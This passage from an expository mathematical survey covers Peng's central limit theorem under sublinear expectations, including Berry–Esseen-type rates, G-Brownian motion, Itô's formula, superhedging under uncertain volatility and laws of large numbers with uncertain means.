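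The resulting error is at most a constant times n^(−1/6) when φ is Lipschitz and third moments are finite. If all third moments vanish and fourth moments are finite, Krylov takes one more term in the Taylor expansion and obtains n^(−1/4). Our step of ±1 or ±2 satisfies these conditions because it is symmetric.

No bound that uses only upper limits on σ̄ and the third moment can have a better exponent than 1/6. Krylov's bound is of this kind. Its constant depends on the set of models only through these two quantities, so the bound also covers steps whose distribution changes with n. Suppose the set contains a single model, in which each step takes the values n^(1/3) and −n^(1/3) with probability 1/(2n) each, and 0 otherwise. The third absolute moment is 1 and the variance is n^(−1/3). On average only one of the n steps is nonzero, which is far too few for the distribution of W_n to have a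 normal shape. For large n the mean of |W_n| is about 0.674·n^(−1/6), while a normal variable with the same variance has 0.798·n^(−1/6), so the error for φ(x) = |x| is about 0.12·n^(−1/6).

Krylov conjectures that n^(−1/4) is essentially sharp when third moments vanish. He proposes an example in which each step is 1 or −1 with probability n^(−1/2) each, and 0 otherwise. This example fails because it leaves about 2√n nonzero steps, enough for the ordinary central limit theorem to reduce the error to order n^(−1/2). But steps of ±n^(1/4), with probability 1/(2n) each, do produce an error of order n^(−1/4), so the conjecture still looks right.

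Huang and Liang (2019), in *A monotone scheme for G-equations with application to the explicit convergence rate*, obtain the rate n^(−1/6) using numerical analysis. One can approximate u(1, x) by starting from φ and repeatedly replacing the current function f(x) with Ê[f(x + X/√n)]. After n rounds the value at 0 is exactly Ê[φ(W_n)], so the central limit theorem is the same statement as the convergence of this scheme. Barles and Souganidis had shown that a scheme converges to the viscosity solution if three conditions hold: larger inputs give larger outputs, the values stay bounded, and the scheme reproduces the equation on smooth functions. The first two follow from the axioms of a sublinear expectation, and the third holds with an error of order n^(−1/2).

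When each step is ±σ, the scheme is familiar in finance as a binomial tree on which one chooses the worst volatility at every node. Huang and Liang adapt it to price options under uncertain volatility.

Their rate holds in any number of dimensions, and for functions that are only Hölder continuous with exponent β it becomes n^(−β/6). In one dimension they also gave the first explicit constant. For a Lipschitz function with constant L, and with m₃ = Ê[|X|³], the error is at most

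2124·L·(1 + m₃^(1/3))·(1 + m₃^(2/3) + m₃)·n^(−1/6).

For our step, m₃ = 8. With L = 1, the constant is 2124·3·13 = 82,836. Huang and Liang say that it is not sharp.

### Stein's method without a Stein equation

When σ̲ > 0, the G-heat equation smooths φ for us, and we can hope for a better rate than n^(−1/6). Song (2017), in *Normal Approximation by Stein's Method under Sublinear Expectations*, combined this smoothing with a technique that Charles Stein introduced in 1972. In the classical setting, one first solves the equation

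f′(x) − x·f(x) = φ(x) − E[φ(Z)]

for f. Substituting a random variable W for x and taking expectations turns the right-hand side into the error E[φ(W)] − E[φ(Z)]. The left-hand side involves only W, and is often easy to estimate.

The natural counterpart for the G-normal distribution would be G(f″(x)) − ½x·f′(x) = φ(x) − Ê[φ(ξ)], but this equation generally has no solution. Song instead moves gradually from X to ξ. For s between 0 and 1, let φ_s(x) = u(s, √(1 − s)·x) and w(s) = Ê[φ_s(X)]. Then w(0) = Ê[φ(X)] and w(1) = Ê[φ(ξ)], so the error is the integral of w′. For almost every s,

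w′(s) = E_P[G(φ_s″(X)) − ½X·φ_s′(X)]/(1 − s),

where P is a model that attains the upper expectation of φ_s(X).

The two terms in the bracket nearly cancel if X and ξ have the same variance interval. When φ_s″ varies little over the range of X, φ_s′(X) is close to φ_s′(0) + X·φ_s″(0), so the second term in the bracket has a mean close to ½φ_s″(0)·E_P[X²]. Since P maximizes the expected value of φ_s(X), this mean is close to G(φ_s″(0)), and so is the first term. Song shows that the difference is at most twice the Hölder constant of φ_s″ times Ê[|X|^(2+γ)].

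For a sum, we can replace the steps by G-normal ones, one at a time, and add up the errors. The total depends on how the Hölder constant of u_xx behaves as the remaining time t goes to 0. Song takes a bound at t = 1 from the theory of nonlinear equations and rescales it. If u solves the G-heat equation, so does u(εx, ε²t)/ε, with the same Lipschitz constant, so the bound at time t has order t^(−(1+γ)/2). For γ < 1 the integral of this bound down to t = 0 is finite, and the total error is at most a constant times n^(−γ/2).

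The theory shows that an exponent γ between 0 and 1 exists and depends on σ̲ and σ̄, but it does not give the value of γ. Krylov remarks that γ should apparently tend to zero as σ̲ does, in which case his own rate of n^(−1/6) would be better for small σ̲. The constant in Song's bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), so letting γ approach 1 does not give a bound of order n^(−1/2).

For convex and concave test functions, Fang and colleagues got around this problem. In those cases u solves an ordinary heat equation, so it has derivatives of every order and a third derivative of order 1/t. For convex φ with Lipschitz constant L, they prove that the upper expectation of φ(W_n/σ̄) differs from its normal limit by at most

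L·(2 + Ê[|X/σ̄|³])·(1 + ln n)/√n.

For concave φ, one divides W_n by σ̲ and replaces the factor in the first bracket by 2σ̄/σ̲ + Ê[|X/σ̲|³]. The logarithm comes from summing 1/t over the remaining times 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. These results cover a risk-averse maxmin decision maker with a Lipschitz utility function, but they don't cover most other functions.

### A bound of order (1 + ln n)/√n for every Lipschitz function

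Song (2026), in *A Berry–Esseen Bound of Order (1+log n)/√n for Peng's Central Limit Theorem*, removed the restriction to convex and concave functions. Suppose that σ̲ > 0, the terms are one-dimensional and m₃ is finite. For every bounded φ with Lipschitz constant L and every n ≥ 1, the error is at most

(L/√n)·(2A·m₃·ln n + 2σ̄), with A = 4σ̄²/(πσ̲⁴).

The new ingredient is that u_xx(t, ·) is Lipschitz in x, with constant at most AL/t. This is the case γ = 1, which the general theory did not cover.

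The proof relies on a lemma about linear equations z_t = a(t, x)·z_xx, where a is at least some λ > 0 and can otherwise vary almost arbitrarily. If |z| ≤ K at some time, the slope of z after a further time h is at most K/√(πλh). In Song's probabilistic argument for this, two particles start at x and y and diffuse at the local rates. The same noise drives them in opposite directions until they meet, and then they move together. The difference z(x) − z(y) after time h is at most 2K times the probability that they have not yet met. Their distance fluctuates with volatility at least 2√(2λ), so this probability is at most |x − y|/(2√(πλh)).

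Differentiating the G-heat equation shows that u_x and u_t both solve a linear equation of this kind, with a = G′(u_xx) and λ = ½σ̲². Song uses the lemma twice:

- The Lipschitz constant of u never grows, so |u_x| ≤ L.
- The lemma for u_x, from time 0 to t, gives |u_xx| ≤ √2·L/(σ̲√(πt)).
- Since u_t = G(u_xx), it follows that |u_t| ≤ σ̄²L/(σ̲√(2πt)).
- The lemma for u_t, from time t/2 to t, shows that the slope of u_t in x is at most 2σ̄²L/(πσ̲²t).
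- G has slope at least ½σ̲², so we can recover u_xx from u_t, and this multiplies the Lipschitz constant by at most 2/σ̲². The result is AL/t.

G has a corner at 0 and φ may have kinks, so Song first smooths both and removes the smoothing at the end.

A solution need not have a third derivative in x everywhere. One example is the wave solution e^(−1.125t)φ(x) from the previous section, with σ̲ = 1 and σ̄ = 2. At x = π/3, where φ changes from concave to convex, its third derivative jumps from 3.375 to about 0.844, and the solution's third derivative jumps in the same ratio at all later times. The ratio is 4, or σ̄²/σ̲², because the slope of u_t in x is continuous there while the factor that converts u_t into u_xx changes abruptly. The second derivative has a corner at this point but is still Lipschitz.

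With this estimate, Song replaces the steps by G-normal ones. Replacing the i-th step contributes at most 2m₃/√n times the integral of AL/t from 1 − i/n to 1 − (i − 1)/n. For the first n − 1 steps, these integrals add up to AL·ln n. For the last step, the integral diverges at t = 0, so Song bounds that step's contribution directly. A single step, original or G-normal, moves the sum by at most σ̄/√n on average and so changes φ by at most Lσ̄/√n on average. Adding the bounds for the original and G-normal steps gives the term 2σ̄ in the bound.

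### The guarantee and the actual error

Our step of ±1 or ±2 has σ̲² = 1, σ̄² = 4 and m₃ = 8, so A = 16/π. With L = 1, Song's bound is about (81.5 ln n + 4)/√n, which falls below 0.1 only once n reaches about 250 million. The table shows the same calculation for the other bounds.

| Bound | Test functions (Lipschitz) | Must σ̲ be positive? | Rate | n that guarantees an error below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
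| Song, 2017 | all bounded | yes | n^(−γ/2), γ unspecified | no explicit constant |
| Fang and colleagues | convex | no | (1 + ln n)/√n | 7.6 × 10⁵ |
| Fang and colleagues | concave | yes | (1 + ln n)/√n | 3.8 × 10⁶ |
| Krylov | all | no | n^(−1/6), or n^(−1/4) for this step | no explicit constant |
| Huang and Liang | all bounded below | no | n^(−1/6) | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| Song, 2026 | all bounded | yes | (1 + ln n)/√n | 2.5 × 10⁸ |

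These numbers are guarantees that hold for every test function of the stated kind, and the actual error can be far smaller. Take φ(x) = |x|. The opponent always uses σ = 2, so the upper expectation of |W_n| is twice the mean absolute value of an ordinary coin-tossing sum divided by √n. For n = 4 this is 1.5, and the limit is 1.596, so the error is already below 0.1. For n = 100 it is about 0.004. The 2026 bound for n = 100 is 38, which is useless, because the error for a function with L = 1 can never exceed 2σ̄ = 4. The bound only improves on this trivial limit when n reaches about 49,000. (Cutting |x| off at a high level, to make it bounded, changes none of these figures noticeably.)

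No bound that holds for all Lipschitz functions can improve on the 1/√n part of the rate. In our example S_n is always a whole number, so W_n is a multiple of 1/√n. Let φ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest such multiple, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Then φ(W_n) is always 0. Under the standard normal law, which is one of the models in the limit, φ has a mean of about 1/(4√n), so the error is at least that large. For n = 100 this is 0.025, compared with an error of 0.004 for |x| and a guaranteed bound of 38.

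It is unknown whether the logarithm is necessary. The classical bound for Lipschitz functions under a single law has no logarithm. Song notes that the factor ln n comes from cutting off the integral of 1/t at 1/n, and that the argument does not show this factor to be optimal.

The theorem does not cover indicators, and therefore probabilities, because indicators are not Lipschitz, but the argument that the previous section used for events gives a weaker rate. We replace the indicator of W_n > c with a ramp of width δ. The ramp has slope 1/δ, so Song's bound gives an error of order (1 + ln n)/(δ√n), and the ramp changes the limiting upper probability by at most a constant times δ. The best choice of δ gives an error of order √(1 + ln n)·n^(−1/4). For a single law, the Berry–Esseen theorem gives n^(−1/2), and it is an open question whether the same rate holds for a set of models. *Prokhorov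 distance with rates of convergence under sublinear expectations* (2020) studies a related measure of error, which compares the probability of an event with that of a slightly enlarged one.

In higher dimensions the best general rates are still n^(−1/6) and, when the covariance is non-degenerate, n^(−γ/2) if that is faster. Song's proof recovers u_xx from u_t by inverting G, which works only in one dimension. When d > 1, the second derivatives form a symmetric matrix with d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and the single number u_t does not determine them.

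## How do the sums become G-Brownian motion?

The central limit theorem describes W_n, the rescaled sum after all n steps, but not the path leading to it. For a single model, Donsker's theorem shows that the whole rescaled path converges to Brownian motion. When the variance is uncertain, the path converges to G-Brownian motion instead.

### Building an expectation on paths

Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Invariance principle for long-memory linear processes under sublinear expectations*, define G-Brownian motion as a process B with three properties:

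- B_0 = 0.
- The increment B_{t+s} − B_t is Peng-independent of the values of B at any finite number of dates up to t.
- This increment has the same distribution as √s ξ, where ξ is G-normal.

The third property largely follows from weaker ones. Denis and colleagues note that increments that are independent and stationary (their distribution depends only on the length of the interval) must be G-normal if Ê[B_t⁴] ≤ Ct² for some constant C. This bound excludes jumps, whose fourth moment is of order t for small t, and drift, whose fourth power grows like t⁴.

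To construct such a process, Peng starts with quantities that depend on the path at finitely many dates. We hold the earlier values fixed, solve the G-heat equation from the last date back to the one before, and repeat until we reach time 0. For example, suppose σ̲ = 1 and σ̄ = 2, and let X = B_{1/2} and Y = B_1 − B_{1/2} be the increments over the two half-periods. To find Ê[XY²], we first hold X at x. The upper expectation of xY² is then 4x/2 = 2x if x is positive and x/2 if x is negative. This function of x is convex, so we get its upper expectation by treating X as an ordinary normal variable with mean 0 and the largest variance, 4 · ½ = 2. Therefore Ê[XY²] = (2 − ½)·E[X⁺] = 1.5/√π, or about 0.846.

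Listing an extra date that the quantity ignores doesn't change the result, because solving the equation for a time s and then for a time t is the same as solving it for s + t. The resulting functional is the G-expectation. It extends to limits of such quantities under the distance Ê[|X − Y|], which include every bounded continuous function of the path.

### From random walks to continuous paths

Let W_n(t) be the path that equals S_k/√n at time t = k/n, with straight lines in between. According to *Hyperfinite Construction of G-expectation* (2018), Ruan introduced the invariance principle for G-Brownian motion. Zhang (2015), in *Donsker's invariance principle under the sub-linear expectation*, proves it for i.i.d. steps in Peng's sense, with mean zero under every model and Ê[(X₁² − b)⁺] → 0 as b grows. The theorem states that

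Ê[φ(W_n(·))] → Ê[φ(B)]

for every bounded continuous function φ of a path on [0, 1]. Continuity means here that φ changes little when every point of the path moves only a little.

Suppose first that φ depends only on the path at times ½ and 1. With the first half of the walk held fixed, the central limit theorem applies to the sum over the second half. The resulting functions of the midpoint converge uniformly on bounded ranges, so we can apply the theorem again to the first half. The same argument works for any finite number of times. Tightness extends the result to φ that depends on the whole path. For large n, a path drawn through the walk's values at sufficiently many times is close to the whole walk, except on an event of small upper probability. Replacing the walk with this path therefore barely changes the upper expectation of φ.

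Under a single model, the laws of all weighted sums aX + bY determine the joint law of X and Y, so one can prove joint convergence by checking each weighted sum separately. This method fails under model uncertainty, as an exercise in Peng's book shows. If X and Y are the two increments above, every weighted sum of them is G-normal, but the pair is not. The function G(A) of the pair is symmetric in X and Y, so a G-normal pair with the same G would have the same upper expectation for XY² and X²Y. But these upper expectations are 0.846 and 0, because Peng independence is not symmetric.

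The theorem also applies to the maximum of the walk. Volatility affects only how fast B moves along a Brownian path, so an opponent who wants B to reach a level c > 0 should always use σ̄. Zhang finds that the upper probability of reaching c by time 1 converges to 2Φ(−c/σ̄) and the lower probability to 2Φ(−c/σ̲). With σ̲ = 1, σ̄ = 2 and c = 1, these limits are 61.7% and 31.7%, compared with 41.1% and 10.6% for ending above 1. Under a constant volatility, the chance of reaching a level is always twice the chance of ending above it. Here the ratio is 1.5 for the upper probabilities and 3 for the lower ones, because an opponent targeting the end point gains by switching volatility at c.

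The chance of staying in a narrow band is more sensitive to volatility. The upper probability that the path stays within ½ of its starting point until time 1 is about 0.9%, and the lower probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Zhang uses similar estimates to prove a version of Chung's law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how small max|S_k| can get relative to √n as n grows. In this version, the limit inferior of √(8 ln ln n/(π²n))·max|S_k| lies between σ̲ and σ̄ with lower probability 1.

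That last result also assumes that upper probabilities are continuous, meaning that if events shrink to A, their upper probabilities fall to that of A. Our step of ±1 or ±2 violates this assumption. For every n, the event that exactly one step in the whole sequence has size 2, and that it comes after the n-th step, has upper probability 1. But as n grows, these events shrink to the empty set, which has upper probability 0.

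### A proof from ordinary probability

Dolinsky, Nutz and Soner (2011), in *Weak Approximation of G-Expectations*, reach G-Brownian motion without using the central limit theorem for sublinear expectations. In one dimension, their n-step set contains every model in which each step has mean zero given the past and its square lies between σ̲²/n and σ̄²/n. They prove that, for every continuous φ of at most polynomial growth, the largest expected value of φ over this set converges to the G-expectation of φ as n grows.

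For the upper bound, they take a nearly optimal model for each n. These models are tight, and in any limit the path has no drift and a squared volatility between σ̲² and σ̄². For the lower bound, they start from a continuous-time model whose volatility is a continuous function of the past, and imitate it with coin tosses by applying the same function to the walk's past.

The steps in Dolinsky and colleagues' setting are independent in Peng's sense, because the set of possible laws for the next step is the same after every history and the whole set of models is rectangular. In one dimension and for bounded φ, their result therefore also follows from Zhang's theorem. They call the relation to Peng's theorem nontrivial because the steps are not independent, which is true under individual models.

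The convergence can fail when φ is not continuous. Every interpolated walk has finitely many straight pieces, so its length is finite, but when σ̲ > 0 the limiting path has infinite length with probability 1 under every model. As Dolinsky and colleagues point out, the indicator of infinite length therefore has upper expectation 0 for every n and 1 in the limit.

Their compactness argument gives no rate of convergence. *Numerical schemes for G-Expectations* (2011) gives error estimates for a slightly different discrete model, using a theorem for approximating general discrete-time martingales directly.

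### One Brownian motion with a controlled volatility

Denis and colleagues describe the models behind the G-expectation explicitly. Let W be a standard Brownian motion under an ordinary probability measure. Then

Ê[φ(B)] = sup E[φ(∫θ dW)],

where the supremum is over all adapted volatilities θ with values in [σ̲, σ̄]. Adapted means that θ_t may depend on the path of W up to time t but not on anything later. The integral is the limit of sums in which each small increment of W is multiplied by the volatility chosen just before it. This is the continuous-time version of the experimenter who picks σ_i after seeing the first i − 1 outcomes.

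To prove the formula for a function of B_1 alone, let v(t, x) be the largest expected value of φ(x + ∫θ dW) when the integral runs from t to 1. An opponent who behaves well up to time t + h and optimally afterwards loses nothing by splitting the problem at t + h, so

v(t, x) = sup E[v(t + h, x + ∫θ dW)],

where the integral now runs from t to t + h. This is the dynamic programming principle. It holds because the opponent can combine two volatility rules by following, after each history, whichever is better from then on. Rectangularity plays the same role for discrete steps. Letting h shrink shows that v is a viscosity solution of the G-heat equation with time running backwards, and there is only one such solution. For functions of several dates, Denis and colleagues apply the argument to one interval at a time.

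Dolinsky and colleagues show that the opponent cannot raise the upper expectation of any bounded continuous function by randomising, that is, by letting the volatility depend on noise unrelated to W. This result does not cover discontinuous functions such as the indicator of B_1 > 0. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *The Existence of Invariant Sublinear Expectations for G-SDEs*, extend the representation to all bounded measurable functions of the position at one time, provided the volatility is bounded away from zero.

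### Why no single measure covers all the models

Suppose we observe a Brownian path with constant volatility σ from time 0 to time 1, divide the period into m equal parts and add up the squares of the m increments. The sum has mean σ² and standard deviation σ²√(2/m). With m = 1000, it is about 1 ± 0.04 if σ = 1 and about 4 ± 0.18 if σ = 2. As m grows, the sum converges to σ², so we can determine σ from the whole path.

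Let A_σ be the set of paths for which the limit is σ². The model with constant volatility σ gives A_σ probability 1, and every other constant-volatility model gives it probability 0. Models related in this way are mutually singular. Models that differ only in drift do not raise this problem.

If there were only two volatilities, we could use the average of the two models as a reference measure, and any event with probability 0 under the average would also have probability 0 under both models. With an interval of volatilities, no reference measure works. There are uncountably many disjoint sets A_σ, but a probability measure can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. So every reference measure gives probability 0 to some A_σ that has probability 1 under one of our models.

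Without a reference measure, "almost surely" has no single meaning. Denis and colleagues call an event polar if its upper probability is 0, meaning that it has probability 0 under every model, and say that a property holds quasi-surely if it fails only on a polar event. For example, the paths of B quasi-surely satisfy |B_t − B_s| ≤ C|t − s|^α on any bounded period, for every α < ½ and some C that depends on the path and on α. Discarding a set of probability 0 under each model separately is not enough to prove this, because the union of uncountably many such sets need not be polar.

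Some standard tools also fail for general functions. For σ̲ = 1 and σ̄ = 2, let A_n be the event that the sum of squares converges to a number strictly between 1 and 1 + 1/n. These events shrink to the empty set, yet each has upper probability 1, since the volatility could be constant and just above 1. Denis and colleagues recover convergence for decreasing sequences of integrable functions that are quasi-continuous, meaning continuous outside open sets of arbitrarily small upper probability. The G-expectation extends to exactly the quasi-continuous functions whose large values contribute negligibly to the upper expectation. These therefore include all bounded continuous functions of the path but not all bounded measurable ones. With only one model, they would include all bounded measurable functions too.

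### Quadratic variation as an uncertain clock

The limit of the sums of squares up to time t is the quadratic variation ⟨B⟩_t. For a standard Brownian motion it equals t. For G-Brownian motion it is the accumulated squared volatility, ∫θ_s² ds, and quasi-surely

σ̲²t ≤ ⟨B⟩_t ≤ σ̄²t.

Under each model, B is a Brownian path run on this clock. At time 1 the clock reads between σ̲² and σ̄², which explains the formulas for the highest point.

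The clock's distribution is simple. Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Wishart Processes under Nonlinear Expectation*, state that

Ê[φ(⟨B⟩_t)] = max { φ(v) : σ̲²t ≤ v ≤ σ̄²t }.

The left side cannot exceed the right, because ⟨B⟩_t always lies in this interval, and the two sides are equal because a constant volatility can achieve any value in it. So ⟨B⟩_t has the maximal distribution, which describes uncertainty about a number without any noise around it. In the example, the upper expectation of (⟨B⟩_1 − 2)² is 4, attained when ⟨B⟩_1 = 4, and the lower expectation is 0, attained when ⟨B⟩_1 = 2.

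Peng points out that ⟨B⟩ also has stationary, independent increments, so it can be regarded as a kind of Brownian motion too. However long we have observed ⟨B⟩, it can still increase by anything from σ̲²s to σ̄²s over the next s units of time. If the volatility were instead an unknown constant, observing even a brief initial part of the path would determine the rest of ⟨B⟩.

This uncertainty can also affect quantities that are deterministic in classical limit theorems. Li and colleagues study the eigenvalues of large symmetric matrices whose entries are G-Brownian motions. When the volatility is known, the distribution of the eigenvalues approaches a fixed semicircular curve as the matrix grows, but when the volatility is uncertain, the limit also depends on the quadratic variation.

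### Itô's formula

Ordinary calculus fails for Brownian paths because the squares of their increments do not vanish when added up. For a smooth function f, a Taylor expansion over each small interval gives f′(B) times the increment plus ½f″(B) times its square. Adding these terms and refining the intervals leads to Itô's formula for G-Brownian motion:

f(B_t) = f(0) + ∫f′(B_s) dB_s + ½∫f″(B_s) d⟨B⟩_s,

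where both integrals run from 0 to t. The classical formula for standard Brownian motion has ds in place of d⟨B⟩_s. Here the last term remains uncertain, while the first integral has mean zero under every model if f′ does not grow too quickly.

For f(x) = x², the formula becomes

B_t² = 2∫B_s dB_s + ⟨B⟩_t.

A short walk illustrates the discrete version. Starting from 0, the walk takes the steps +2, −1 and +1, so it visits 2, 1 and 2. Multiplying each step by the position before it gives 0, −2 and 1, and twice their sum is −2. The squared steps add up to 6. Adding −2 and 6 gives 4, the square of the final position. In the continuous version, the integral has mean zero, so the upper expectation of B_t² equals that of ⟨B⟩_t, which is σ̄²t, and the lower expectation is σ̲²t.

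For f(x) = x³, the last term is 3∫B_s d⟨B⟩_s, which explains the skewness found earlier. The opponent raises the mean of B_1³ by making ⟨B⟩ grow quickly while B is positive and slowly while it is negative. With σ̲ = 1 and σ̄ = 2, using volatility 2 when B is above zero and 1 when it is below gives a mean of about 3.19, compared with about 4.0 for the optimal rule described earlier.

The formula for B_t² also shows that a process M can be a martingale under Ê when −M is not. A process M is a martingale under Ê if, at every date t, the upper expectation of any later value, given the path so far, equals M_t. Take M_t = B_t² − σ̄²t. Over a further time s, the upper expectation of B² rises by σ̄²s, which the second term cancels, so M is a martingale. For −M_t = σ̄²t − B_t², the upper expectation uses the smallest expected increase in B², which is σ̲²s. The upper expectation of −M therefore rises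 by (σ̄² − σ̲²)s, so −M is not a martingale when σ̲ < σ̄. In the example, Ê[M_1] = 0 but Ê[−M_1] = 4 − 1 = 3.

By Itô's formula, M_t is the sum of 2∫B_s dB_s and ⟨B⟩_t − σ̄²t. The first part and its negative are both martingales under Ê, because the first part has conditional mean zero under every model. The second part never increases. Under a single probability measure, a martingale with this property must be constant, but under Ê the second part is a martingale without being constant, because the opponent can keep it constant by always using σ̄ but can also choose a lower volatility.

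### Option prices when volatility is uncertain

The G-heat equation appeared in finance before Peng's work. In 1995, Avellaneda, Levy and Parás, and independently Lyons, asked what the seller of an option should charge if the volatility of the underlying asset is known only to lie in an interval. Denis and colleagues explain that this early work covered options whose payoff depends only on the final price. Peng and, separately, Denis and Martini later treated payoffs that depend on the whole path. Peng learned of Denis and Martini's paper while revising *Multi-Dimensional G-Brownian Motion and Related Stochastic Calculus under G-Expectation*.

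In the simplest version, interest rates are zero, trading is free, and B_t is the change in the asset's price since time 0. (Models of share prices usually apply the volatility to percentage changes, which adds a factor to the equation but leaves the argument the same.) The seller must pay φ(B_1) at time 1. Let u solve the G-heat equation with initial value φ, and suppose that the seller charges u(1, 0) and holds u_x(1 − t, B_t) units of the asset at each time t. Applying Itô's formula to u(1 − t, B_t) gives

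φ(B_1) = u(1, 0) + ∫u_x dB − K, with K = ∫G(u_xx) dt − ½∫u_xx d⟨B⟩.

The first two terms on the right are the seller's final wealth. G(u_xx) is the largest value of ½σ²u_xx over the volatility interval, so K is never negative. So the seller can always pay the buyer and keep K, which is positive if the volatility was not always the worst for this option. This argument doesn't depend on the asset's expected return, so the hedge also works if the price has a drift.

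A seller who charged less than u(1, 0) could not be sure of covering the payment, because under the worst model trading gains average zero and the payment averages u(1, 0). The upper expectation is therefore the superhedging price, the smallest amount that guarantees the payment under every model. The lower expectation is the most a buyer can pay and still be sure not to lose money after hedging. A price between the two gives neither side a riskless profit.

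A digital option pays a fixed amount if the final price exceeds a threshold c, and nothing otherwise. Its price range is the range of the tail probability derived earlier. The table compares the digital option with other payoffs for σ̲ = 1 and σ̄ = 2.

| Payoff at time 1 | Lower price | Price under a constant volatility | Upper price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if B_1 > 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 1 if B_1 > 1 | 0.106 | 0.159 to 0.309 | 0.411 |
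| 1 if B has reached 1 | 0.317 | 0.317 to 0.617 | 0.617 |
| B_1 if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 to 0.798 | 0.798 |

The first row shows that testing a price with several constant volatilities can hide its dependence on volatility. Each constant volatility gives exactly 0.5, but the option pays off two thirds of the time if volatility is high while the price is below the threshold and low while it is above. The last row is an ordinary call option, whose payoff is convex, so the two extreme constant volatilities do give the correct range.

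To superhedge a digital option that pays 100 if B_1 > 0, the seller charges 66.67 and initially buys 26.6 units of the asset. If the volatility is constant at either 1 or 2, then on average the option pays 50 and the seller keeps 16.67.

As with the capital rules discussed earlier, a seller should price the whole book of options at once. This option and another that pays 100 if B_1 ≤ 0 each require 66.67 when priced separately, but together they always pay exactly 100, so the seller needs only 100 to cover both.

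## What happens when the mean is uncertain too?

In the central limit theorem so far, each term had mean zero under every model. Chen and Epstein illustrate an uncertain mean with a trial that ends in success, failure or a neutral result, which count as 1, −1 and 0. Each trial follows one of two laws. Success has probability 0.6 and failure 0.1 under the favourable law, and these probabilities are swapped under the unfavourable law. A neutral result has probability 0.3 under both. The mean is 0.5 under the favourable law and −0.5 under the unfavourable one, and the variance is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 under both. As in the adaptive set, the law can depend on earlier results.

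Dividing S_n by √n no longer gives a useful limit. If the law stays the same for 10,000 trials, S_n has a standard deviation of about 67 but a mean of 5,000 or −5,000. An opponent who sees the earlier results can also bring W_n close to any number x by using the favourable law while the sum is below x√n and the unfavourable law while it is above. The sum reaches x√n after about 2|x|√n trials and then stays within a few units of it, which is negligible after division by √n. So for every bounded continuous φ, Ê[φ(W_n)] converges to the supremum of φ over the real line, whatever the details of the two laws.

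### Averages

Dividing by n instead gives the law of large numbers, which Peng proved in the form

Ê[φ(S_n/n)] → max { φ(μ) : μ̲ ≤ μ ≤ μ̄ }.

The limit is the maximal distribution, which appeared in the previous section as the law of the uncertain clock ⟨B⟩_t. In the example, the upper expectation of (S_n/n)² tends to 0.25 and the lower expectation tends to 0. The maximal distribution puts no weights on the values in the mean interval, so it is not a uniform distribution on that interval.

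Fang and colleagues show how quickly the average approaches the interval. If σ̄² now stands for the largest variance of a term about each model's own mean, their bound is

Ê[dist²(S_n/n, [μ̲, μ̄])] ≤ 2[σ̄² + (μ̄ − μ̲)²]/n,

where dist is the distance from the average to the nearest point of the interval.

A short argument gives a smaller bound. Under any model in the adaptive set, the mean m_i of X_i given the earlier results lies in the mean interval, and so does the average of the m_i. The distance from S_n/n to the interval is therefore at most |Σ(X_i − m_i)|/n. Each deviation X_i − m_i has mean zero given the past, so the deviations are uncorrelated, and the expected square of their sum is at most nσ̄². The left-hand side of the bound is therefore at most σ̄²/n. After 10,000 trials, the root-mean-square distance in the example is at most 0.0067, compared with 0.017 from the published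 bound.

The same argument gives a rate of n^(−1/2) for vectors whose possible means fill any bounded convex set. By contrast, Fang and colleagues' bound for a polygon grows with the number of corners, and their rate for a disc is n^(−2/5).

The law of large numbers follows for any φ with Lipschitz constant L. φ(S_n/n) exceeds the maximum of φ over the interval by at most L times the distance from S_n/n to the interval, so its upper expectation exceeds that maximum by at most Lσ̄/√n. In the other direction, the opponent can steer the average towards any μ in the interval by using the highest mean for a suitable fraction of the terms and the lowest mean for the rest.

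The upper probability that the average lies in [a, b] tends to 1 if [a, b] overlaps the mean interval, and to 0 if they are disjoint. Chen and Epstein also give a limit of 1 when the intervals share only an end point, but that limit is too high. In the example, the upper probability that the average is at least 0.5 tends to ½, because the opponent's best strategy is to use the favourable law throughout.

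### Averages that never settle

Unlike in the classical theorem, the average need not converge. Suppose the opponent uses the favourable law up to trial 10, the unfavourable law up to trial 100, the favourable law up to trial 1,000, and so on. The average then keeps swinging between about −0.41 and 0.41.

Fang and colleagues state the general result: if μ̲ < μ̄, there is no random variable η for which Ê[|S_n/n − η|] tends to zero. Their printed proof contains a sign error, but the result is correct. Let A be the average of the first n terms, A′ the average of the next n, and (A + A′)/2 the average of all 2n. If such an η existed, A and (A + A′)/2 would both be close to it for large n, so the upper expectation of the distance between them would tend to zero. But by Peng independence,

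Ê[|A − (A + A′)/2|] ≥ ½Ê[A − A′] = ½(Ê[A] + Ê[−A′]) = ½(μ̄ − μ̲).

In the example this is 0.5 for every n. The opponent achieves it by using the favourable law for the first n trials and the unfavourable law for the next n.

A weaker strong law does hold if the variances are bounded. The classical strong law for martingales then implies that the average of the deviations X_i − m_i converges to zero with probability 1 under each model. So with lower probability 1, every limit point of S_n/n lies in the mean interval. Marinacci (1999) and Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005) had proved laws of large numbers for capacities, which are non-additive probabilities. Peng notes that their framework and methods are quite different from his.

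### Two scales in one sum

The law of large numbers describes where the average can go but removes all the noise. In 2008, Peng proved a theorem that keeps both. Each term is now a pair (X_i, Y_i). X_i has mean zero under every model and may have an uncertain variance, while Y_i may have an uncertain mean. If the pairs are i.i.d. in Peng's sense, then

Ê[φ((X₁ + … + X_n)/√n + (Y₁ + … + Y_n)/n)] → u(1, 0)

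for every continuous φ of at most polynomial growth, where

u_t = G(u_x, u_xx), u(0, x) = φ(x), with G(p, a) = Ê[pY₁ + ½aX₁²].

The proof follows u along the partial sums, as before. A new pair (X, Y) moves the position by X/√n + Y/n, which changes u by u_x·X/√n + (u_x·Y + ½u_xx·X²)/n, apart from smaller terms. The first part has mean zero under every model. The upper expectation of the second part is G(u_x, u_xx)/n. The variance of Y does not affect the limit, because Y² appears only with a factor of 1/n².

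If every Y_i is zero, the equation is the G-heat equation. If every X_i is zero, it becomes u_t = μ̄u_x⁺ − μ̲u_x⁻. The solution u(t, x) is then the maximum of φ(x + μt) over all μ in [μ̲, μ̄], so the law of large numbers is a special case.

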